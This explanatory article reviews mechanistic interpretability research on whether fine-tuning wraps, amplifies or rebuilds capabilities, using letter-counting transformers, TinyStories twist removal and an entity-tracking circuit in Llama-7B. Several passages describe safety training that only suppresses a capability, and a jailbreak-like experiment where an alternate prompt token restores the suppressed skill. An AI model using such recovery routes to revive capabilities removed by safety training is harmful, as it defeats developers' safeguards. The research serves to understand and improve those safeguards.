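# Pretrained capability strength as a predictor of wrapper-like fine-tuning

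## What fine-tuning can do to a skill the model already has

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous collection of general text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions, so that later predictions come closer to the real text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples that serve one purpose, such as following instructions, solving arithmetic problems or refusing dangerous requests.

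A base model can often do part of a fine-tuning task already, because web text contains arithmetic, instructions and dangerous advice. So when fine-tuning improves a model, it may have added a new ability or only changed how the model uses one it already had. Since 2023, several research groups have looked inside fine-tuned models to find out which happened. Many of them describe a small change on top of a pretrained mechanism, or the same mechanism working more strongly. It is less settled whether measuring the strength of the ability in the base model alone could have predicted this.

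### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use "fine-tuning" only for continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. A lower learning rate moves the weights less at each step, so this method tends to make modest changes, although full fine-tuning can change every weight.

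Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model has a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned model uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-2 update to it, in which B has two columns and A has two rows, holds about 49,000. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

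The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's computation. A LoRA update has few parameters, but it can affect many layers at once and change how information passes between them. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight slightly and alter only one step of the calculation. The relevant change is in the mechanism, and finding it requires some idea of where in the network the calculation happens.

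### A model that counts letters

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its result to. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same for every input.

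A typical layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the last position in a sentence can collect information from an earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that they often retrieve facts. Each component adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later component deletes it. A late layer can therefore change the model's answer while the earlier result remains in the stream.

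A model that counts the letter a in a string should answer 2 when given "c a b a b b". Jain and colleagues use this kind of task, and their hand-written version of the program marks each position holding an a, selects the marked positions and outputs how many there are. In a transformer, an early layer could mark the positions, an attention head at the end of the string could collect the marks, and an MLP layer could turn the collected amount into a number. This mechanism is realistic. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) gives a construction in which attention produces a quantity that varies with the number of copies of a token, and a single hidden neuron is enough to pass it on. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports counting rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

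Here, a model has a capability if it can compute the right answer for a defined set of inputs, whether or not the answer appears in its output. Under Jain and colleagues' more precise definition, the model has the capability if, for every input in the set, a linear readout at some layer gives the correct answer. The set of inputs is part of the definition. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers, and a model that counts letters in short strings may fail on long ones.

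### Four tools

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). For the counting model, a probe could learn to output the number of a's from the activations after the second layer. If it succeeds on new strings, the count is present at that layer, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model uses the count. If the probe fails, the count may still be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover well, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

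Ablation switches off a component, for instance by overwriting its output with zeros, and pruning removes weights or neurons. If the counting model gives wrong answers with the collecting head off, that head took part in the counting. If its answers stay correct, the head may still have taken part, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails.

**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "c a b a b b" and saves the output of the collecting head, then runs it on "c a b c b b", which has one a instead of two, and overwrites that head's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from 1 to 2, the head carries the count. The two strings have the same length and the same number of b's, so neither can explain the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret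 activation patching*, stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary.

Circuit discovery applies patching to the whole network, treating the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the routes between them. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automate the procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts at the output, overwrites the activation on each incoming edge, keeps the edges where this makes a difference, and repeats the search one step further back. The remaining edges form the circuit for the task. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces when the rest of the model is off.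 If the full model counts correctly in 90 strings out of 100 and the circuit alone in 81, faithfulness is 0.9. Circuits are seldom complete, and Barez and colleagues estimate that they usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the letter-counting model to count b's instead of a's. Counting b's is the target capability, the one the new task requires. Counting a's is a neighbouring capability if its output happens to help on the fine-tuning data.

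Suppose a model that counts a's is fine-tuned to count b's, and every string in the fine-tuning data happens to contain exactly one more b than a, as "c a b a b b" does. The model could then score perfectly by counting a's as before and adding one. Adding one would be a **wrapper**, Jain and colleagues' term for a small, localized transformation on top of a pretrained capability that stays intact. If f is the old count and g adds one, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). A probe on the middle layers would still find the number of a's, and pruning the few neurons that add one would bring back the old answers. On "a a c b a c", the fine-tuned model would answer 4, but the correct answer is 1.

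A wrapper does not always fail in this way. If the task were to give one more than the number of a's, adding one to the count would be right for every string. Jain and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how relevant the old capability is to the new task. They call it strongly relevant if a simple transformation of it solves the whole task, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on the fine-tuning examples. They use the word "wrapper" mainly for the weakly relevant case.

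**Amplification** means that fine-tuning makes a method the base model already has work better, without changing the method. Suppose the base model can count b's, but unreliably, perhaps because its collecting head puts part of its attention on other letters. Fine-tuning might sharpen the attention on b's, or bring in a second head that does the same collecting. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) frames its study of fine-tuned models in these terms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) distinguishes how strongly a model uses a circuit from when it uses it. For example, a base model might count b's after one wording of the question and not after another, and fine-tuning might only extend the range of wordings that activate the circuit.

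In **rewiring**, the skill uses mostly the same components, but many of the connections between them change. The collecting head might now take its marks from a different early layer, one that picks out b's, and pass its total through a different MLP layer on the way to the output. The list of important components would be almost the same before and after, so a researcher who switched off whole heads would miss the change but could find it by patching single edges. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts changes in nodes and edges separately.

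The last possibility is a **new circuit**. Heads that played no part in counting now find and collect the b's, and the old a-counter contributes nothing to the answer. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looks for attention heads that emerge in this way during post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a finished product. *TuCo* (2025) idealizes the fine-tuned model's final activations as the sum of the input, the contributions of the pretrained circuits and the contributions of circuits that fine-tuning created. The old capability may survive unused, or fine-tuning may erase it.

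The borders between these outcomes are not sharp. A wrapper is also new circuitry, and the sum in *TuCo* would count it as fine-tuning. It is distinct because it depends on the old capability. If the a-counter is disabled, a model with a wrapper can no longer answer questions about b's, while a model with a new b-circuit still can. There is no equally clean test to separate amplification from a new circuit. One extra head that repeats an existing job is amplification, but twenty extra heads, with the original ones now contributing little, look more like a replacement. The level of detail also matters, since a circuit described in terms of whole heads cannot show a change inside a head.

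### The claim and how to test it

The claim is that fine-tuning makes smaller and more localized changes the stronger a capability already is in the base model. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they write that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms on tasks the base model already performs well. They doubt that the same holds for tasks it initially performs badly.

Testing whether the strength of a pretrained capability predicts wrapper-like fine-tuning requires capabilities of differing strength, a measurement of that strength before fine-tuning, and a comparison of the mechanism before and after. The training has to be the same in each case, because a higher learning rate or a longer run can produce a larger change by itself. It would count against the claim if fine-tuning regularly rebuilt strong capabilities, or if weak ones needed only a minor adjustment. The claim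 could also be true for the less interesting reason that a base model that already gets 98% of the answers right leaves few errors to correct, so its weights may hardly move whatever the mechanism looks like. The claim is more informative if strength still predicts the kind of change among tasks where fine-tuning clearly improves performance.

The claim that pretrained capability strength predicts wrapper-like fine-tuning has two versions, which need separate evidence. The first concerns the target capability. If the base model already counts b's well, fine-tuning will amplify that skill. The second concerns a related capability. If the base model counts a's well and b's badly, fine-tuning will wrap the a-counter wherever the data allow it. Both versions predict a small change, but an amplified b-counter should work on new strings, while a wrapped a-counter breaks as soon as the accidental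 pattern in the data disappears.

Predicting when fine-tuning will be wrapper-like is mostly useful for capabilities that developers want to remove. If safety training only puts a wrapper around the ability to give dangerous advice, the ability is still in the model, and later training can bring it back. Jain and colleagues warn that this may happen by accident when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. With a reliable predictor, developers would know in advance when to expect a superficial removal. If pretrained capability strength is such a predictor, the capabilities that pretraining established most firmly would be the ones that fine-tuning is least likely to delete. Developers who want to add a skill could use the same predictor to judge when a short round of fine-tuning should be enough.

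Whether a capability counts as strong depends on the measure, and researchers use at least four: how accurately the base model performs the task, how often the task appeared in pretraining, how easily a probe can extract the relevant information from the activations, and how little further training the model needs. These can disagree. A base model might answer wrongly because the question's format is unfamiliar, even though its middle layers represent the correct number of b's in a string. The capability would then be weak by accuracy but strong by extractability, and fine-tuning might only need to connect the count to the output, a small change that low accuracy would not have predicted. Pretrained strength may therefore predict wrapper-like fine-tuning under one measure but not another.

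## Varying how often a skill appears in pretraining

Researchers can most easily test whether a skill's strength predicts the outcome of fine-tuning when they can set that strength themselves. They can't do this with a commercial language model, because nobody can list the skills in its web training text or how often each one appears. Jain and colleagues instead built small models, chose how often each skill would appear in pretraining, and then fine-tuned the models on the same task. They also attached a condition to the term "wrapper" that later summaries often omit.

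### Defining capability and relevance

The paper's formal scheme divides every input x into an identifier, x_i, which specifies the task, and the data, x_d, on which the model performs it. For a letter counter, the identifier might mean "count the a's" and the data would be the string. The linear-readout test of a capability covers every input with that capability's identifier. The authors call this an idealization, since few capabilities in a real model would be right on every input.

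A capability is strongly relevant to a fine-tuning task if a simple transformation of it still works beyond the fine-tuning examples, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on those examples. The paper's example is continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because such words usually appear in bad reviews but a good review can open with "definitely not bad".

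Neither definition mentions how good the base model is at the capability. The experiments introduce strength by varying how often the model sees the capability in pretraining. A model that saw many examples of counting b's has a b-counter, which is strongly relevant to counting b's because g does not need to change its output. A model that saw hardly any has only its a-counter to build on, which is weakly relevant if the numbers of a's and b's are correlated in the fine-tuning data. So when the paper compares "strongly relevant" with "weakly relevant" models, they differ both in the strength of the target capability, measured by pretraining frequency, and in which capability fine-tuning can reuse.

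### A model compiled to count a's

In the simplest case, the model has a perfect neighbouring capability and no target capability. Jain and colleagues built such a model with Tracr, a library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. Their model counted a's and had three blocks, each with one attention head and an MLP. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count b's. In a chosen fraction of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the model could get those strings right by adding a constant to its old answer.

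At a learning rate of 10⁻², the model learned to count b's properly even when 80% of the fine-tuning strings had this pattern, scoring 97.0% on new strings without it. That score fell to 39.3% when 90% of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern and to 0.2% when all of them did, although in the last case the model still answered 98.3% of pattern strings correctly. Attention maps explain the difference. The model attended to both a's and b's after fine-tuning on strings without the pattern, but it kept attending to a's and almost ignored b's after fine-tuning on pattern strings alone.

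The authors then looked for the added constant by pruning. They ranked the weights by how much removing each one should reduce the model's error on counting a's, then set the top one to zero. In models fine-tuned on pattern strings, this raised accuracy on counting a's by over 60%. It had no such effect in models that had learned from strings without the pattern. Pruning could also have raised accuracy by making the model always guess a common number, but the pruned model still gave a range of counts.

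A second compiled program shows that a model can reuse a neighbouring capability without learning a shortcut. The program returns the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off one position in its last. The fine-tuning task asks for a letter of a different rank. At a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the model kept the sorting step and changed only the reading step. Its accuracy on strings without a spurious pattern was 91.1% when the fine-tuning strings also lacked the pattern, and 88.6% when every fine-tuning string had a pattern that offered a shortcut. Sorting helps to find a letter of any rank, so a small change to the reading step solves the whole task. At 10⁻³, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step, and accuracy on strings without the pattern was 28.5% even when the fine-tuning strings lacked it too.

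### Setting the strength of b

A compiled model either has a capability or lacks it, so the main experiment uses a transformer that learns its capabilities from data. It has about 3 million parameters and six blocks, with six attention heads per block. The training strings come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds a string by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules, choosing at random when several rules apply. Each string has 250 letters drawn from a, b and c. Special tokens at the front specify a task and a letter, for example to count the a's in the last 40 positions. Pretraining covers five such tasks in equal proportions, including counting letters, counting pairs of letters and finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence.

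The authors varied how often each letter was the one the model had to count or find. In the three main settings, a and b have shares of 0.999 and 0.001, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.3 of the examples. Pretraining ran for 200,000 steps at a learning rate that peaked at 10⁻³. Fine-tuning then trained each model for 10,000 steps only to count b's. In the fine-tuning data, b occurs exactly once more than a in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the strings, depending on the setting. The main analysis compares a medium and a small learning rate. The appendix lists these as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and adds a large rate of 10⁻⁴.

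Before fine-tuning, the models counted a's almost perfectly in every setting. They counted b's with 27.1% accuracy when b had a share of 0.001, and with 99.9% accuracy when it had a share of 0.1 or 0.3. The table shows how accurately each model counts b's after fine-tuning, on strings where the pattern does not hold. High accuracy means the model really counts b's.

| Share of b in pretraining | Accuracy on b before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning rate | 0% pattern | 50% pattern | 80% pattern | 100% pattern |
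|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 99.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 27.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 51.8% | 23.7% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 30.5% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 73.9% |

When b was rare in pretraining, the model took the shortcut. At the small rate, with the pattern in 80% of the fine-tuning strings, it answered 99.7% of pattern strings correctly, but its accuracy on the others fell from 27.1% before fine-tuning to 8.9%. The same data did no harm when b was common in pretraining. The model already had a working b-counter, and the 20% of strings without the pattern were enough to keep it in use.

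In the last column, every fine-tuning string has the pattern, so counting b's and adding one to the number of a's give the same answers, and the data favour neither. Models that had started at 99.9% still drifted towards the shortcut. At the medium rate, the model with b at 0.3 scored 90.1% on strings without the pattern after 1,000 steps, but only 19.6% after 10,000. With b at 0.1, the score fell from 58.3% to 3.6%. A frequent target capability slowed the drift but did not prevent it. One likely reason for the drift is that these models were slightly less accurate on pattern strings than on ordinary ones, which left errors that the shortcut could correct. After 1,000 steps at the small rate, for example, the model with b at 0.1 got 94.2% of pattern strings right.

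The base models with b at 0.1 and 0.3 are both 99.9% accurate, but after 10,000 steps at the small rate on pattern strings alone, their accuracy on the other strings is 30.5% and 73.9%, respectively (last column). Base accuracy had reached its ceiling and no longer distinguished the two models, while pretraining frequency still did.

### Pretraining for less time

Frequency can mislead too, because the same share of b in pretraining can lead to different outcomes depending on how long pretraining lasts. After 50,000 steps, the model with b at 0.1 counted b's with only 15.8% accuracy, against 99.7% for the model with b at 0.3. Fine-tuning at the small rate, with the pattern in 80% of the strings, left the model with b at 0.1 at 12.3% accuracy on strings without the pattern. A model pretrained on the same mixture for 200,000 steps ended at 99.3% after the same fine-tuning. The two models differed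 only in the length of pretraining, and in this comparison the base model's accuracy was the better guide.

The number of b examples in pretraining does not by itself determine how accurately a model counts b's either. A model trained for 50,000 steps with a b share of 0.1 was trained on about 25 times as many b examples as one trained for 200,000 steps with a share of 0.001, but it was less accurate, at 15.8% against 27.1%. The longer training on other letters probably helped the second model count b's. Neither model counted them reliably.

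Most of these base models either count b's almost perfectly or fail most of the time, but the task of finding a letter's sixth occurrence gives a case in between. After 50,000 steps of pretraining, the three models found the sixth b with 3.2%, 69.9% and 91.5% accuracy. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on this task at the medium rate, with a spurious pattern in 80% of the strings. On strings without the pattern, the models reached 45.9%, 80.2% and 91.6%. The order stayed the same. Three models are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, but they suggest it is gradual rather than a threshold.

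### Damage to the old skill

The claim under test covers how much the model changes as well as whether it learns the new task. One sign of a large change is damage to counting a's, a skill that fine-tuning did not require the model to lose. With no pattern in the data and a medium learning rate, accuracy on a's fell from 100% to 10.2% in the model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining, but only to 85.3% where b had a share of 0.1 and to 97.5% where b had a share of 0.3. All three models could count b's almost perfectly by the end of fine-tuning.

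So fine-tuning had a milder effect on the rest of the model when the target capability was strong, meaning frequent in pretraining. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the model already got 99.9% of its answers right and had few errors to correct.

Fine-tuning also damages the model's behaviour more than the underlying mechanism. The model that scores 10.2% on counting a's may still compute the number of a's but fail to report it, so Jain and colleagues examined the models' internals.

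### Pruning and probing the wrapper

In the grammar-trained model, they pruned neurons (rows of a weight matrix) instead of individual weights. As in the compiled model, they chose the ones whose removal should most reduce the error on counting a's. They ran the main test on the models with the rarest b. After fine-tuning at the small rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and removed its ability to answer questions about b's. This is the expected result if those neurons held the "add one" step.

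Choosing neurons by their effect on the error in counting a's makes recovery more likely than choosing them at random. But zeroing a few rows cannot build a letter counter, so the counter must have been there already. Pruning also failed to find a wrapper in some models. In those fine-tuned at the large learning rate, it found one only if every fine-tuning string had the pattern.

The second test used a linear probe on the output of each of the six blocks. In most settings, the probe recovered the number of a's about as well as in the base model, and at similar depths. Accuracy dropped only at the medium rate in models that had rarely counted b's. In a further set of probes, the number of a's became easier to recover as the share of fine-tuning strings with the pattern rose. This fits the wrapper account well, since a model that answers by adding one to the number of a's needs that number,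 while a model that learns to count b's properly doesn't.

These results support a more limited version of the abstract's claim that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. The claim holds for the low learning rates and for data with a usable shortcut. But fine-tuning at the medium rate on strings without the pattern substantially changed a model with a weak b-counter, and the change was more than a wrapper. The model learned to count b's, stopped giving correct counts of a's, and partly lost its internal record of the number of a's.

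In the appendix, Jain and colleagues report that a wrapper can also form in models that already count b's well. At the large rate, they found what they call an inhibitor, a wrapper that blocks the old capability without building on it. Pruning partly restored the a-counter in models with a strong b-counter that had learned from strings without the pattern. The inhibitor appeared mainly in the models with the longest pretraining. A strong target capability therefore does not rule out a wrapper, which in this case suppresses the a-counter while the model uses its b-counter.

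### Training the old skill back

Reverse fine-tuning trains a fine-tuned model on its original task again. The authors argue that if the old skill returns after a few steps, fine-tuning cannot have changed it much. They retrained the models to count a's at lower learning rates than those used for fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the models relearned the skill from scratch. The control was a model pretrained to count b's, which had to learn to count a's for the first time during fine-tuning.

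Models with a strong b-counter counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, even those that had stopped doing so after fine-tuning on pattern strings alone. Models with a weak b-counter needed about 3,000 steps. The control needed 4,500, and reached perfect accuracy only at the medium rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest evidence that a capability survived in the weak b-counter models, especially as the control could reuse its own letter counter. The pruning result is better evidence for them. The strong b-counter models recovered 4.5 to 45 times faster than the control, which is much harder to explain without a surviving a-counter.

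Jain and colleagues also tried a more aggressive kind of fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's, instead of only teaching it to count b's. Probes could still read the number of a's from these models, and reverse fine-tuning brought the a-counter back about as fast as it had after the milder training.

Another experiment imitates jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In pretraining, the model saw three different tokens that all meant "count". The first appeared with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. The model was then fine-tuned to count b's using the first token, and asked to count a's. It failed with the first token but succeeded perfectly with either of the others, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. When b had been rare, performance with the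 other two tokens also suffered. In this setting, a strong target capability confined the effect of fine-tuning to the wording used in training, so rephrasing the prompt recovered the old skill.

### A strong target or a strong neighbour

Pretrained strength has two different effects in these experiments. When the model can already count b's, fine-tuning mostly leaves it counting b's, which the paper describes as amplifying the use of that capability. When the model counts b's badly but a's well, and the number of a's reliably predicts the answer in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning wraps the a-counter. In the original results, the wrapper is clearest where the target capability is weak, and the strong capability it wraps is a neighbouring one.

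Short summaries tend to merge the two. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how one model uses names and descriptions, describes the finding as "a thin wrapper over capabilities that stay in place". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the experiments, together with work on amplified circuits, as evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to what is already there. Both summaries are accurate, but they omit the condition that the target capability is weak. Without it, a reader could conclude that the better a base model is at a task, the more likely fine-tuning on that task is to produce a wrapper, which the counting results contradict.

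The merged summary does less harm in the case of safety training. The target there is refusing dangerous requests, and the neighbouring capability is answering them, which pretraining may have firmly established. Barez and colleagues use "wrapper" in this sense, for a layer that suppresses capabilities without removing them. A strong capability under a wrapper is expected here, but it is the capability that developers want to suppress.

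The evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence for wrapping. The paper infers amplification from accuracy, probes and fast retraining, without comparing the b-counter's circuit before and after fine-tuning. The strong base models also already scored 99.9%, so there was little left to amplify. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined the mechanism directly in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Fine-tuning on the task amplified the existing mechanism, and fine-tuning on corrupted data changed it only locally.

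The experiments also never vary the strength of the neighbouring capability on its own. The a-counter is at or near 100% in every counting model that Jain and colleagues tabulate, and a's share of pretraining falls as b's rises. The results therefore support the prediction that a weak target capability leaves room for a shortcut. They do not show how strong the neighbour has to be before fine-tuning wraps it, or whether a weak neighbour would push the model to learn the task properly.

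The fine-tuning data matter as much as the strength of either capability. A wrapped a-counter fits these data only because they contain a planted pattern in which adding one to the number of a's gives the right answer. At the medium rate, when half the strings broke the pattern, even the model with the weakest b-counter learned to count b's with 98.1% accuracy. Coincidences in real data are seldom perfect or this simple, but a real model has far more neighbouring capabilities that might happen to fit. The experiment shows that wrapping can happen under these conditions, but not how often it happens in practice.

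### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate changed the outcome about as much as pretraining frequency did. For the model with the weakest b-counter and the pattern in 80% of the strings, fine-tuned accuracy on strings without the pattern was 8.9% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 85.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 99.8% at 10⁻⁴. The model took the shortcut at the smallest rate and learned to count b's at the largest. Small steps keep the weights close to the base model's, and from there it is easier to learn to add one to an existing count than to learn a new counter.

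The compiled model behaved the same way. At 10⁻³ it never learned to attend to b's, and it reached only 27.2% on strings without the pattern even when no fine-tuning string had the pattern. At 10⁻¹ it counted b's perfectly on strings without the pattern even when up to 90% of its fine-tuning strings had the pattern, but fine-tuning damaged the a-counter so badly that reverse fine-tuning at a low rate could not restore it.

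A higher rate helps only if some of the data contradict the shortcut. When every string contained the pattern, the grammar-trained models scored 1.6%, 9.4% and 16.0% on strings without it, even at the large rate. The compiled model scored 0.7% at its highest rate.

Jain and colleagues defend the low learning rates as typical of practice. But every fine-tuning run lasted 10,000 steps, so the weights also moved less in total at lower rates. Some of the changes at 10⁻⁶ may be small because training ended too early. At that rate, the model with the weakest b-counter was still at only 51.8% after training on strings without the pattern, and a longer run might have moved it further from its starting point. The paper's results therefore do not distinguish a preference for wrappers from training that stopped early.

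If a strong target capability is one that fine-tuning leaves largely in place, then how strong it must be also depends on the learning rate. When 80% of the strings contained the pattern, a b-counter at 27.1% was too weak to prevent the shortcut at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but almost strong enough at 10⁻⁵.

### Removing plot twists from a story model

A 3-million-parameter model that counts letters is very different from a language model that writes. Jain and colleagues narrowed the gap somewhat by pretraining 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the version they used, each story follows an instruction that lists, among other things, features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The models wrote coherent stories of several paragraphs and could include a twist on request.

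This time, three fine-tuning methods were used to remove a capability, writing stories with twists. Filtering continues training on stories without twists. Mix and match does the same but also relabels foreshadowing as a twist, so that the model produces foreshadowing when asked for a twist. Randomization adds the twist instruction to stories that have none, which teaches the model to ignore the request. Each model was then trained on stories that all had twists, to see how quickly the capability came back. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

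The table gives the share of generated stories that a separate classifier labeled as having a twist. The classifier was 92% accurate on held-out stories. The columns show the number of retraining steps.

| Removal method | Fine-tuning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomization | medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
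| Filtering and mix and match | medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomization | small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering and mix and match | small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering by itself hardly removed the behaviour. After fine-tuning at the small rate, 69% of the stories still had a twist. Only randomization brought the figure down to the control's 12%, so the randomized models give the fairest comparison with the control. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% and 44% of the randomized models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the difference had disappeared.

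The percentages are noisy. In one row, the share of twists goes from 88% to 50% and back up to 75% as retraining continues. All but one of the 28 figures are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was computed from about 16 stories. If so, the 44% and 31% after 30 steps correspond to seven stories and five stories.

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is less noisy and supports the same conclusion. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps of retraining to a level the control never reached. Probes on the activations could still detect whether a story had a twist, almost as well as in the untouched model at the small rate and somewhat less well at the medium rate. Recognizing a twist is easier than writing one, so the probe results alone would not establish that the skill had survived.

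The TinyStories experiment therefore confirms, in a more realistic model, that fine-tuning at low learning rates can hide a capability without deleting it. It does not test whether the capability's pretrained strength predicts this, because it compares only pretraining with twists and pretraining without them. Including twists in 0.1%, 10% and 30% of the pretraining stories would have repeated the design of the counting experiment.

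The control also learned twists rather easily, in 3,000 steps, even though they had been left out of its pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in, even after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Twists may have been easier because the story model had already learned most of the necessary skills from stories with foreshadowing and bad endings, whereas detailed knowledge of pathogens has to come from the data. If so, a measure that gives both target capabilities a strength of zero leaves out the neighbouring skills that made twists easier to learn.

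## Existing circuits that fine-tuning strengthens: entity tracking and other tasks

Jain and colleagues inferred amplification from accuracy, probes and quick retraining. A more direct test is to find the circuit for a task in the base model, fine-tune the model, and examine the circuit again. Prakash and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama-7B. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons in GPT-2 small and newer models.

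### Objects in boxes

Each test prompt lists seven objects and the boxes that hold them, and the model must then name the object in one of the boxes. A shortened example is "The lamp is in Box K, the spoon is in Box Q, the ticket is in Box D. Box Q contains the", where the right next word is "spoon". Guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. Because the list names each object before its box, the model can't answer by finding the earlier mention of "Box Q" and copying what came next.

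Prakash and colleagues found the circuit by patching paths between attention heads, working backwards from the output. They took the patched activations from a sentence with different objects, boxes and question, and measured how much the probability of the correct object fell. This gave a circuit of 90 heads. Removing those that contributed less than 1% left 72, with a few heads counted more than once because they act at several positions.

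The 72 heads form four groups that work in sequence. For the question "Box Q contains the", the steps are:

1. Five "structure readers" act at the first mention of Q, in the list. They attend mostly to the words of their own clause, "the spoon is in Box Q".
2. Twenty "position detectors" act at the Q in the question. They collect information from the first Q about where its object stands in the list.
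3. Seven "position transmitters" act at the last word, where the model has to produce its answer, and bring that information there.
4. Forty "value fetchers", also at the last word, use the position to attend to "spoon" and copy it to the output.

The middle groups pass along the object's place in the list, and the object itself enters only at the last step. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations between sentences about different things. Suppose the answer is the second object in the first sentence and the third object in the second sentence. If the position heads carried the object, copying their output from the second sentence into the first would make the model name an object from the second sentence. If they carried the place in the list, the model would name the third object in the first sentence, which it tended to do. By this test, 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14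 of the 20 detectors carry position, and all 40 value fetchers carry the object. The researchers could not establish what the structure readers contribute and named them after their attention pattern.

Prakash and colleagues conjecture that the model may be counting boxes. Filler text at the start of a sentence hardly disturbed the position signal, but an extra box clause there did disturb it.

### The box circuit after fine-tuning

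The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users shared online. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same problems with full fine-tuning. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average, which removes any information about the particular sentence, and left all the MLP layers intact.

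| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

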